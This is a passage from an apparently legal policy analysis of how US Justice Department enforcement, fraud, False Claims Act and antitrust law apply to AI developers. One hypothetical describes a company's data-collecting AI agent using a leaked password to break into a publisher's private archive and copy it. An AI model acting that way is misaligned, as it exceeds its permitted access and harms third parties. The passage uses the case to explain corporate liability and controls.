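He also wrote that detecting a problem "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively" if the company then promptly repairs the problem and reports itself. An incident that a developer catches and reports could therefore count in its favor.

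The memo also draws on the Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed at the White House in September. At its launch, the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Blanche calls the Accord "informative" and cites its call for rigorous internal controls and quick detection of faults. Breaking a promise in the Accord is not itself a crime, but prosecutors investigating a company for something else could ask why it fell short. Two weeks before the memo, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) had advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and the memo strengthens the case for that advice.

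Blanche states that the memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology, test, recordkeeping method or compliance structure. He adds that the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI and that the task force may revise the guidance as the technology changes. These disclaimers also keep the memo within the department's own policy. In *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), the Attorney General forbade guidance that claims to bind private parties without formal rulemaking.

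### From investigation to settlement

Since 10 March 2026, a single policy has governed how the department rewards companies that report their own crimes. It covers every corporate criminal case except antitrust, as JD Supra's *One Policy For All* explains, and replaces the separate policies of individual US attorneys. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, had complained of uneven results between offices, long investigations and too many monitors.

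The possible outcomes run from no charges to a conviction:

| Outcome | Criminal charge | What the company usually accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | None | Giving up its profits from the crime and compensating victims |
| Non-prosecution agreement | None, if it keeps the agreement | A penalty, cooperation and better controls |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file it, then drop it if the company keeps the agreement | The same, plus an admission of the facts and sometimes a monitor |
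| Guilty plea | Conviction | A fine, often probation, and sometimes a monitor |

To earn a declination, a company must report the crime voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the causes, and the case must have no serious aggravating circumstances. The company must report directly to the department, before the government knows about the crime or is about to find out. Even if someone at OpenAI had committed a crime, the company's public disclosure in July might not have qualified, because Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement.

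Companies that narrowly miss a declination can still get generous terms. The Criminal Division's May 2025 policy, which preceded the current one, offered them a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, no monitor, and a fine 75% below the low end of the usual range. For companies that qualify for neither, prosecutors decide the form and length of the settlement, the compliance duties and the penalty, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

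A deferred prosecution agreement gives prosecutors strong leverage over a company. The company admits a detailed statement of facts and promises not to contradict it. If the department decides that the company has broken the agreement, it can revive the charges and use those admissions at trial. The agreements usually leave that decision to the department alone. A judge must approve delaying the trial, but the federal appeals court in Washington, DC held in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016) that judges may not reject an agreement because they think its terms are too lenient.

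Some agreements add a monitor, usually an outside lawyer with a team of specialists. The company pays the monitor, who reports to the department on whether the promised reforms are working.

Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker, signed an agreement of this kind in December 2019 over bribery and false accounting in several countries, including Djibouti and China. It paid a criminal penalty of about $520 million and roughly $540 million more in a related civil case. It also accepted a monitor for three years. The monitor could inspect records, visit offices and interview employees, but had no right to legally privileged material. Ericsson had to adopt the monitor's recommendations or propose alternatives, keep giving prosecutors evidence about the old crimes, and report any signs of new ones.

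The department concluded that Ericsson had broken those last two promises. The company had failed to hand over all its information about the Djibouti and China schemes, and had been slow to disclose evidence about its business in Iraq. The department said this had prevented it from charging certain individuals. In March 2023 Ericsson agreed to plead guilty to the two original charges, pay about $207 million more and keep the monitor until June 2024.

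A similar agreement with an AI developer could let a monitor read its safety tests, check how it isolates dangerous models and follow up on every serious incident. But the department has become less willing to impose such terms. The Criminal Division's May 2025 rules generally limit agreements to three years. In the same rules, the division told two of its sections to review existing agreements and consider ending some early, according to the National Law Review. A company can improve its chances of early termination by reducing its risks and building a mature compliance program.

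The new Fraud Division will handle some of these cases. In October 2026 its prosecutors were told to follow the department-wide policies when they investigate companies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that they must also "place great weight" on factors that include harm to government programs and threats to national security. Both factors could matter to developers that sell models to federal agencies. The division's prosecutors can also extend an inquiry into related conduct without referring it to another part of the department. Referrals used to give companies a natural point to argue about an investigation's scope, Gibson Dunn's lawyers wrote in Law360.

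The division also plans a whistleblower program to attract substantial tips about business fraud, and a Corporate Enforcement Section will check that companies comply with their settlements, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026). Tips could be especially useful in AI cases, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has hidden a failed safety test. They also put pressure on the company, because an executive who receives an internal complaint has to consider that the employee may already be talking to prosecutors and that the company could lose its chance of a declination by waiting.

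### How the questions would apply to a developer

Suppose Fernhill, an invented AI developer with 400 employees, uses one of its own agents to collect training data from the web. On the second day, the agent finds a leaked password, logs in to a publisher's private archive and starts copying it. A security tool sends an alert to an inbox that nobody reads. On the ninth day, an engineer notices the copying and tells the project manager, who says to let the agent continue until it has the whole archive. An internal audit finds the exchange a month later.

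For the first eight days, Fernhill has probably committed no hacking offense, because nobody there intended the agent to enter the archive. That changes on the ninth day, when the manager knows about the access and chooses to continue it. Fernhill is liable for the manager's crime because the manager was acting as part of the job and trying to benefit the company.

Prosecutors then examine the controls. Fernhill had studied how its customers might misuse its agents but had never assessed its own use of them, which is a design flaw. Its two safety engineers lacked the power to stop a project without the consent of the manager running it. The alert was accurate, but nobody was responsible for reading it, so the program failed in practice. Fernhill had also told the agent to obey the law while giving it open internet access and the ability to enter passwords. After the incidents of summer 2026,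 a prosecutor would probably consider that delegation an unreasonable response to a known risk.

Fernhill's records are better. It keeps its agents' logs for 60 days and its network traffic for a year. The agent had used another company's model to summarize documents, under a zero data retention arrangement, so that company has no copies. Fernhill can explain that it chose the arrangement to protect personal data, and its own logs are enough to reconstruct what happened. But it must stop automatic deletion as soon as the audit finds the manager's reply, or it will lose the most important logs within weeks.

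Fernhill would have a good argument for a declination if it reported the copying to the department promptly, before the publisher discovered it, and then compensated the publisher and gave its safety engineers the power to stop projects. The manager could still face charges. If Fernhill stayed silent and the publisher called the FBI, a deferred prosecution agreement or a guilty plea would be much more likely.

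If the engineer had never noticed the intrusion and the manager had never replied, Fernhill's controls would have been just as bad and the publisher would have lost just as much. But prosecutors would probably have had no hacking offense to charge, and without one they could not have made Fernhill fix anything.

### Whether charging policy works as regulation

Policies like Blanche's arguably work as indirect regulation. A company cannot know in advance whether an employee will commit a crime, and prosecutors will judge its controls as they stood when the crime took place, so it has to build them beforehand. Law firms help by turning the department's policies into instructions for their clients. After the March 2026 policy appeared, for example, Faegre Drinker's *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) urged directors to fund the teams that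 respond to misconduct.

The December memo could also affect developers through their contracts with customers. It applies to companies that use AI as well as those that make it, so a bank that buys an AI agent may demand logs good enough to satisfy a prosecutor. A developer that wants the bank's business would have to supply them, even if the department never investigated either company.

The department can impose its views only on companies it already suspects of a crime, so a careless developer that breaks no law never has to answer Blanche's questions. Even for companies under suspicion, the threat is limited. Blanche repeated in December 2025 that the department's "first priority" is to prosecute individuals, and that some corporate misconduct does not warrant criminal charges against the company, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement*.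 The department's depleted workforce makes charges even less likely.

The policies also give little assurance to companies that follow them. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Deputy Attorney General’s Keynote Address at ACI Conference* (2025) notes that Blanche has described them as internal guidance for prosecutors, and the Department of Justice's May 2025 memo on white-collar crime states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could spend heavily on controls and still face charges. Because most cases settle, judges will rarely get to decide what counts as a reasonable control for an AI agent.

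The memo will probably change how developers keep records and assign responsibility more than how safe they make their models. Logs and clear lines of authority are useful in almost any investigation, so companies have a reason to invest in them. Longer safety testing before a release is harder to justify on these grounds, because releasing an undertested model is usually not a crime.

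## Fraud and false claims about AI

A developer that lies about its safety tests to get money from investors or customers may commit fraud. Prosecutors can use fraud law against false claims in a developer's marketing, but the law sets no standards for building or testing a model.

### Wire fraud and securities fraud

Wire fraud covers almost any lie told for money over a phone line or the internet. Under 18 U.S.C. 1343, prosecutors must prove that the defendant:

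- took part in a scheme to get money or property by deception;
- intended to defraud;
- told a material lie, meaning one that could influence the victim's decision;
- used an interstate communication, such as an email, to carry out the scheme.

A scheme can be wire fraud even if it fails or leaves the victim no poorer. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor had won painting work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory, but the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions because the lie had helped win the contracts. A developer could likewise commit wire fraud by winning a customer with invented safety results, even if the model worked well and was worth its price.

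Securities fraud covers lies connected with the sale of shares and other investments. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prosecutors must show that the defendant willfully, and with intent to deceive, misled investors about something a reasonable investor would consider important. The law applies to start-ups that sell shares privately as well as to listed companies. The maximum prison sentence is 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, can sue over the same lies in civil court but cannot file criminal charges, so it and the Justice Department often act in parallel.

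### Prosecutions for invented AI

Lawyers call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". Investors expect some optimism from founders, but Nisli (2026) argues that a founder who falsely applies the AI label commits securities fraud.

Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases without human help, except in a few unusual cases. Federal prosecutors charged him in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the app's automation rate was "effectively zero", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly raised more than $40 million. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, which describes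 its parallel civil suit, puts the sum at over $42 million.

The evidence of intent looks strong. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard showing it, and called the figures a trade secret. He also allegedly had investors' orders put first so the app would seem to work smoothly, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). Saniger pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026 he was free on a $250,000 bond, with a court conference set for 5 November. He does not appear to have gone to trial by early December. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers think the case could be the first of its kind to test the government's theories before a jury.

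Other defendants have pleaded guilty. Paul Roberts ran Kubient, an advertising company whose AI tool supposedly detected fake ad views. He was sentenced to a year and a day in prison for a scheme that involved false statements about how well the tool worked and more than $1.3 million in fraudulent revenue (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*). An executive behind MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, admitted to a fraud that included false claims about using AI to make money from subscriber data (PYMNTS, *DOJ Warns Against AI Washing as Ex-MoviePass CEO Pleads Guilty*).

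Some cases that the department presents as AI fraud have little to do with AI. In April 2026 prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software, with inventing customers and revenue. The company reported about $421 million in revenue for 2023, and prosecutors say at least 90% of it was fake. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the alleged crimes were conventional accounting and securities fraud.

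None of these cases concerned a claim about a model's safety. Prosecutors could compare Nate's claims with a number on a dashboard, but developers and outside experts often disagree about what counts as a safe model. A lie about whether a developer ran a particular safety test would be easier to prove than a lie about how safe the model was.

### Claims for federal money

When the customer is the federal government, the department can also use the False Claims Act. This is a civil law, so the department does not need proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

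Under the False Claims Act, the Justice Department must first identify a claim for federal money, such as an invoice, and show that it was false or misleading. An invoice is false if it charges for work that nobody did, and it can be misleading because of what it leaves out. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed a public health program for therapy without revealing that some of its staff lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that such half-truths can violate the Act.

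The company must also have acted knowingly. That includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the department does not have to prove intent to defraud. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that the test is what the company actually believed, so a reasonable excuse that its lawyers think of afterwards is no defense. Old correspondence can therefore be damaging. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a suit against a drug maker that had asked officials to change a pricing rule and been refused. An appeals court let the suit proceed partly because that exchange suggested that the company knew its reading of the rule was probably wrong. Similarly, an email in which an engineer warns that required tests are missing could hurt an AI developer.

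Finally, the falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. Under *Escobar*, if an agency knew about a breach and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material. A developer could raise this defense if officials had routinely ignored missing safety tests.

A company that loses a False Claims Act case pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Sidley's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) gives the current range as $14,308 to $28,619 per claim, and ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* gave the same range in mid-2026. The court may reduce triple damages to double if the company cooperates fully and reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it and before any enforcement action begins.

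### Suits by whistleblowers

Private citizens can sue under the Act on the government's behalf, in suits called *qui tam* suits. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret and gives the department the evidence. The department has 60 days to investigate, though judges often extend this, and then decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and receive 25% to 30% of any recovery, unless the department has the case dismissed.

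Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in fiscal year 2025, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Settlements and judgments under the Act also reached a record that year, exceeding $6.8 billion, although the total includes large judgments that companies have appealed. The department attributes more than 45% of the suits since fiscal 2024 to "data miners", who search public records for suspicious billing, Gibson Dunn reports, so the rise in suits does not mean that more insiders are coming forward. Billing data would not reveal a skipped safety test, so a case against an AI developer would probably need an employee to come forward.

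Companies are also challenging whistleblowers' right to sue. A Florida judge ruled in 2024 that such suits were unconstitutional because whistleblowers exercise government power without being properly appointed. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning on 1 September 2026 but sent the case back for the judge to consider other constitutional objections (Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). Two other appeals courts were considering similar challenges at the time (Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*). If one of these challenges succeeds, the department could still sue, but it would lose its main source of inside information about contractors.

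### What a skipped test could cost

Suppose a developer called Fernhill sells a federal agency access to a model for two years at $1 million a month. The contract requires Fernhill to test each month's version for security flaws. Fernhill states on each of its 24 invoices that it completed that month's tests, but it never ran any.

The penalties are easy to calculate, but the loss is open to argument because the agency received a working model. Fernhill would say the agency lost only the value of the testing, perhaps $3 million. The department might reply that the agency would never have used an untested model, and claim the full $24 million.

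| | If the loss is $3 million | If the loss is $24 million |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages | $9,000,000 | $72,000,000 |
| 24 penalties at the minimum | $343,392 | $343,392 |
| 24 penalties at the maximum | $686,856 | $686,856 |
| Total exposure | $9.34 million to $9.69 million | $72.34 million to $72.69 million |

If the department took over the case and won, an engineer who brought the suit would receive roughly $1.4 million to $2.4 million, based on the lower estimate of the loss. Fernhill would probably try to settle for less. Gibson Dunn notes that the department has traditionally not sought penalties in settlements, although it included them in one in April 2026.

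The number of invoices can greatly change the total. If Fernhill had billed 5,000 government offices separately, the minimum penalties alone would come to about $71.5 million, although the Constitution forbids grossly excessive fines. If it had instead supplied the model through another contractor, the court would count Fernhill's own acts and not the contractor's invoices, so one false test certificate might bring one penalty. The Supreme Court set that rule in *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), as Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *False Claims Act Penalties* explains.

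The statement on the invoices is important because a federal appeals court held in April 2026 that a promise of future compliance could not support a fraud claim under the Act. The case concerned Detroit's bus service for disabled passengers, and the court ruled for the city, which had agreed to follow federal rules. If Fernhill's invoices had not mentioned the tests, the department would have had to argue that the invoices were misleading half-truths, as in *Escobar*, or that Fernhill never meant to run the tests when it signed the contract. The second argument is riskier because the appeals court noted that it had never accepted that theory under the Act.

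Cases about faked tests have succeeded in other industries. In February 2026, two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over allegations that they had skipped required tests on federally funded roads for more than a decade and submitted data copied from earlier reports.

The government could also use its contracts to make developers test their models. President Trump used contracts for another policy in March 2026, when he ordered agencies to add a clause in which contractors certify that they do not run racially discriminatory diversity programs. A clause requiring AI safety tests, with a certificate for each one, would let the department sue over false certificates without a new AI statute. The clause would bind only companies that wanted federal business.

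### False statements to officials

A developer can also commit a crime by lying to the government even when no money is at stake. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a felony to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The speaker does not have to be under oath, and the officials do not have to believe the lie. The maximum prison sentence for most offenses is five years.

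This law could apply to voluntary testing. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests AI models by agreement with developers. A developer can decline to take part, but it may not submit a specially altered model and tell officials it is the version customers will use. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company knew the statement was false and that it could have affected the center's work.

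The statute also covers concealment, but generally only when the law requires disclosure, so omitting information is usually safer for a developer than lying. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), an official had asked government ethics advisers about a golf trip with a lobbyist without telling them everything relevant. A federal appeals court threw out his concealment convictions because voluntarily seeking advice had not created a legal duty to disclose every relevant fact. By the same reasoning, a developer that shares a model with the center but does not mention a worrying internal test has probably not committed this crime, unless the omission makes another of its statements false.

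### Stopping a fraud in progress

Under 18 U.S.C. 1345, the department can ask a judge for an injunction against someone who is committing, or is about to commit, wire fraud and certain other offenses, including false statements to officials. It does not need a conviction or even an indictment. Judges have disagreed about how much proof it needs, with some accepting probable cause and others requiring the usual civil standard. The judge can issue a temporary order before the case ends to prevent continuing and substantial harm. The Department of Justice's *Establishing the National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026), a rule that took effect on 24 August, lets the new Fraud Division seek these injunctions in connection with its criminal cases.

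An injunction is one of the department's fastest tools against fraud, but it has to address the fraud itself. If a developer were selling a model with invented test results, a judge could order it to stop making the claim or stop selling the model on that basis. The developer could probably resume sales once it told customers the truth, even if it had done no testing.

### Penalty cases from the Federal Trade Commission

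The FTC can act against deceptive marketing without proving that the company meant to deceive. In May 2026 it accused three marketing companies of deceiving people about an AI-powered "Active Listening" tool. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the agency's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024.

The FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive claim. It can seek one if the company violates an FTC order or a specific rule, and in some cases if the company knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a case against someone else. The maximum set in January 2025 was $53,088 per violation.

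Before suing for a penalty, the FTC must notify the Attorney General, who has 45 days to take the case. Justice Department lawyers then sue on behalf of the United States, or, if the department declines, the FTC may sue in its own name. An AI developer's risk of a large penalty arises mostly after a first case has ended in an order, which typically lasts 20 years.

In spring 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that the FTC had issued after hearing a false advertising case in-house, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026). New rules would let the FTC seek money from companies that break them, but the ones it proposed that spring cover prices, fees and subscriptions, not claims about AI safety.

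### When a safety commitment becomes fraud

Many developers publish safety policies and commitments, and some have signed the Accord. Whether a broken commitment could support a fraud case depends largely on how specific the commitment was and what the company believed when making it.

A false statement of fact is the easiest kind of false claim to prosecute. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tested whether a model could help build biological weapons, but it never ran the test. Prosecutors could use the company's own records to prove the statement false. They would still need to show that someone knew it was false, that it helped the company get money, and that it could have influenced investors. Investors plausibly care about such tests because an accident could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

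A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is usually too vague to support a fraud claim. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected investors' claims over an insurer's general statements about its commitment to obeying the law, because a reasonable investor would not rely on them. An opinion such as "we believe this model is safe" can be fraudulent if the company does not believe it. It can also mislead if investors would assume the company had tested the model when it had not.

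Fraud is harder to prove when the statement at issue is a promise. The Supreme Court held in *Durland v. United States* (1896) that a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never intends to keep it, but breaking a sincere promise is not enough. In 2016 an appeals court overturned more than $1.2 billion in penalties in a case over Countrywide, a mortgage lender that had promised to sell good-quality loans and was then accused of knowingly selling bad ones. The government had not proved that Countrywide already intended to break its promise when it made it.

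Under that rule, a developer that sincerely promises to test every model and later drops the tests to beat a rival has probably not committed fraud. That changes if it keeps telling customers that it runs the tests, or repeats the promise to new investors after deciding to abandon it. It is also not fraud if the developer runs the tests it described and they miss a serious danger, because its statement that it ran them is still true.

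These rules give developers a reason to promise less. A company that lists 12 tests and says it runs them before every release can face a fraud case if it secretly skips one. One that says only that it is "committed to responsible development" can skip all 12 with far less legal risk. Saying nothing is even safer. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main rule against misleading statements, but they can sue over half-truths.

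WilmerHale advises companies to make sure that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible advice, but the easiest way for a company to follow it is to make its commitments vaguer. Large customers can counter this by insisting on specific promises in their contracts. The public has no such bargaining power, and fraud law imposes no general duty on developers to disclose what they tested or what they found.

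## Antitrust control of mergers, monopolies and pricing software

Antitrust law lets the department challenge how an AI developer grows and competes, even if everything the developer tells investors and customers is true. The department can sue to stop a merger or restrain a monopoly, and it can prosecute rivals that fix prices. It shares its civil powers with the FTC, but only the department can bring criminal charges.

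### How the two agencies divide the work

The agencies decide between them who will investigate a company, usually based on which knows the industry better. In June 2024 they reportedly agreed that the department would lead on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, and the FTC would lead on Microsoft and OpenAI. The department was already responsible for investigating Google and Apple, and the FTC for Meta and Amazon. The arrangement is informal, and the agencies can change it at any time.

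Little is publicly known about the Nvidia inquiry. According to 2024 press reports, the department was examining whether Nvidia penalized customers that also bought other companies' chips. It was also looking at Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software divides work among AI chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the department had sent Nvidia a subpoena, but Nvidia denied this. Nvidia completed the Run:ai purchase that December. The department has not announced any findings, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

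### Advance notice of mergers

Merger review is one of the few areas in which a company must report to the department before it acts. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the department and the Federal Trade Commission of most large acquisitions. The basic threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026, although smaller deals above that amount must be reported only if the companies are also large enough. The threshold rises in most years as the economy grows.

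The companies must then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders. If the reviewing agency has concerns, it issues a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies cannot close the deal until 30 days after both have complied. Complying often takes months. A company that closes early or fails to notify faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

The department can block a merger only by persuading a federal judge to forbid it. The FTC used to run a second case before an in-house judge, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in early 2026 that it would challenge mergers only in federal court, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

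Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The department must define a market, meaning the products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes in a particular area, and then show that the merger would probably harm competition there. It does not have to prove intent, or that prices have already risen. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court let the government presume harm when a merger produces a very large company in a concentrated market. The companies can respond, for example, that new rivals could easily enter or that the market shares are misleading.

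### The concentration index

The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's market share. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with many tiny sellers scores close to zero.

Suppose four companies sell AI coding tools, with market shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The squares of these shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. If the two smallest companies merge, their combined share of 30% contributes 900 instead of 500, and the index rises by 400 to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10.

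Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The coding merger easily meets both conditions. The agencies also presume harm if the merged company would have more than 30% of the market and the index would rise by more than 100. The coding merger just misses this second test because its share would be exactly 30%. The Biden administration wrote the guidelines, and the Trump administration's antitrust officials kept them in February 2025. Judges often consult the guidelines but do not have to follow them.

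The index is a poor guide to some of the most important AI deals. If a company with 40% of a market buys a promising start-up with 1%, the index rises by only 80, which is too little to trigger the presumption. The department could still argue that the start-up would have become a serious rival, but it would have to prove that prediction. The result also depends on how the judge defines the market. A company with 40% of the market for coding tools might have 5% of the market for all AI models.

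The index also does not register a deal between companies that sell different products. If a chip maker bought an AI developer, the index might not rise at all, even though the chip maker could then withhold chips from the developer's rivals. Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division until February 2026, described this as a particular concern in AI mergers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She left after a former deputy publicly complained about lobbying inside the division, and Omeed Assefi took over as acting head.

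### Deals that hire away a start-up's staff

A large company can get much of what it wants from a start-up without buying it, by hiring the founders and best engineers and paying to license the technology. Lawyers call this a "reverse acquihire".

The notice rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets, but not hiring. A non-exclusive license usually does not count as an asset purchase, because the start-up can still license the same technology to others. Purchases of non-voting shares are also exempt, and the 49% stake in Scale AI that Meta bought in 2025 was reportedly non-voting. The companies can therefore conclude that they have nothing to report, however large the payment.

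A letter of 4 February 2026 from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) to both agencies describes six such deals:

| Large company and start-up | Date | Payment | Inquiry mentioned in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | FTC investigation |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not given | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Not given | Department investigation |
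| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | More than $14 billion | None |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | None |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | None |

The senators called the three most recent deals "de facto mergers" and urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. Their best evidence is Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Within weeks of Meta's investment, Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, and many others left because they saw it as part of a competitor. Meta's rivals lost an independent supplier even though Meta had bought less than half of the company.

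The senators also cited 16 CFR 801.90, a federal rule that requires the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid giving notice and to look at the substance of the deal. Prosecuting a violation would still be difficult, because the department would have to show that the purpose of the arrangement was to avoid notice, and a company can usually point to a business reason for wanting the engineers and not the whole firm. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a full year without notice would be about $19.4 million, roughly a thousandth of the price in the Groq deal.

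The agencies have responded with inquiries but no lawsuits. Ferguson announced on 16 January 2026, before the senators wrote, that the FTC would review these deals. Wilson Sonsini, which represented Scale AI in the Meta deal, wrote that month that companies had generally reduced their antitrust risk by taking non-exclusive licenses and avoiding control of the start-up. The firm accepts that the agencies have authority to challenge such deals. Section 7 has no minimum deal size, and the department can sue over a merger it was never notified of, even years later. But the department would struggle to find a useful remedy by then, because a judge can cancel a license or order a sale of shares but cannot send engineers back to their old employer.

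By January 2026 the agencies had also shown strong interest in investments in AI developers by cloud and chip companies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but had challenged none of them. One such deal was the partnership Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025, in which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion. In January 2025, FTC staff had warned that partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies could lock in the dominance of large technology firms. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the part of their report that discussed such risks, and he warned against "headlong regulation" of AI.

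### Shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Someone in both roles could share plans and prices between the companies or discourage them from competing hard. The department does not have to show that either happened. In 2026 the ban applies when each company has more than about $54 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, with exceptions where their competing sales are very small.

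Companies usually fix the problem by having the shared director resign from one of the boards. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies began to compete in phones and the FTC looked into their shared directors. A first violation carries no fine, so a company loses little by waiting until an agency asks.

These overlaps are more common among AI developers than in most industries, because AI developers' investors are often also their competitors. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. The law names directors and officers, and it is not settled whether it also covers observers, who can hear the same confidential discussions.

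### What makes a monopoly illegal

Being a monopoly is legal. To prove monopolization under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the department must show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct, rather than by winning customers with a better product.

Monopoly power is the power to control prices or shut out competition, and courts usually infer it from a large and lasting market share. Exclusionary conduct is harder to identify, because aggressive competition also hurts rivals. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, set out the usual steps for judging it. The government must first show that the conduct harmed competition. The company can then offer a legitimate business reason, and if it does, the government must rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.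 Section 2 is a criminal law, but the department nearly always enforces it through civil suits.

### The Google search case

The department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results.

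The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) puts Google's share of US searches at nearly 90% by 2020, and nearly 95% on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%. The dispute was mainly about whether Google had kept that position by fair means, not about the size of its share. By 2021 it was paying $26.3 billion a year to Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and others, mostly to be the only search engine already set up on a device. Few users switched to another search engine, and some did not know they could.

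Mehta found that these contracts closed off about half of the search market. Rivals therefore got fewer searches and less data about which results people clicked, so they could not improve. Google used the resulting profits to pay for the next round of contracts. It also raised the price of text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without losing its customers.

AI did not feature in the department's original complaint against Google, filed two years before the release of ChatGPT, but it was central by the time the judge came to choose a remedy. In November 2024 the department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and give up its investments in AI companies that might compete with search, including its stake in Anthropic. In March 2025, after hearing that a forced sale could harm the AI companies, the department dropped the demand about AI investments and asked instead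 for advance notice of new ones.

The ruling of September 2025 gave the department much less than it wanted. Google kept Chrome, because Mehta found too weak a link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance to justify taking the browser away. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google go on paying for default placement, provided that its partners can choose a different default each year. He also ordered Google to help its rivals:

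- It must give them a one-time copy of certain data from its index of the web.
- It must share some of the data it collects from users' searches.
- It must supply search results and text advertisements to them for five years. In the first year a rival can use Google's results for up to 40% of its searches, and the limit then falls.

The order's ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's own generative AI products, such as the Gemini app, so that Google cannot repeat with chatbots what it did with search. AI companies can also receive the data and search results if they meet security and privacy standards and have a plan to compete in or with the markets that Google monopolized. A technical committee advises on which companies qualify. The remedies last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*.

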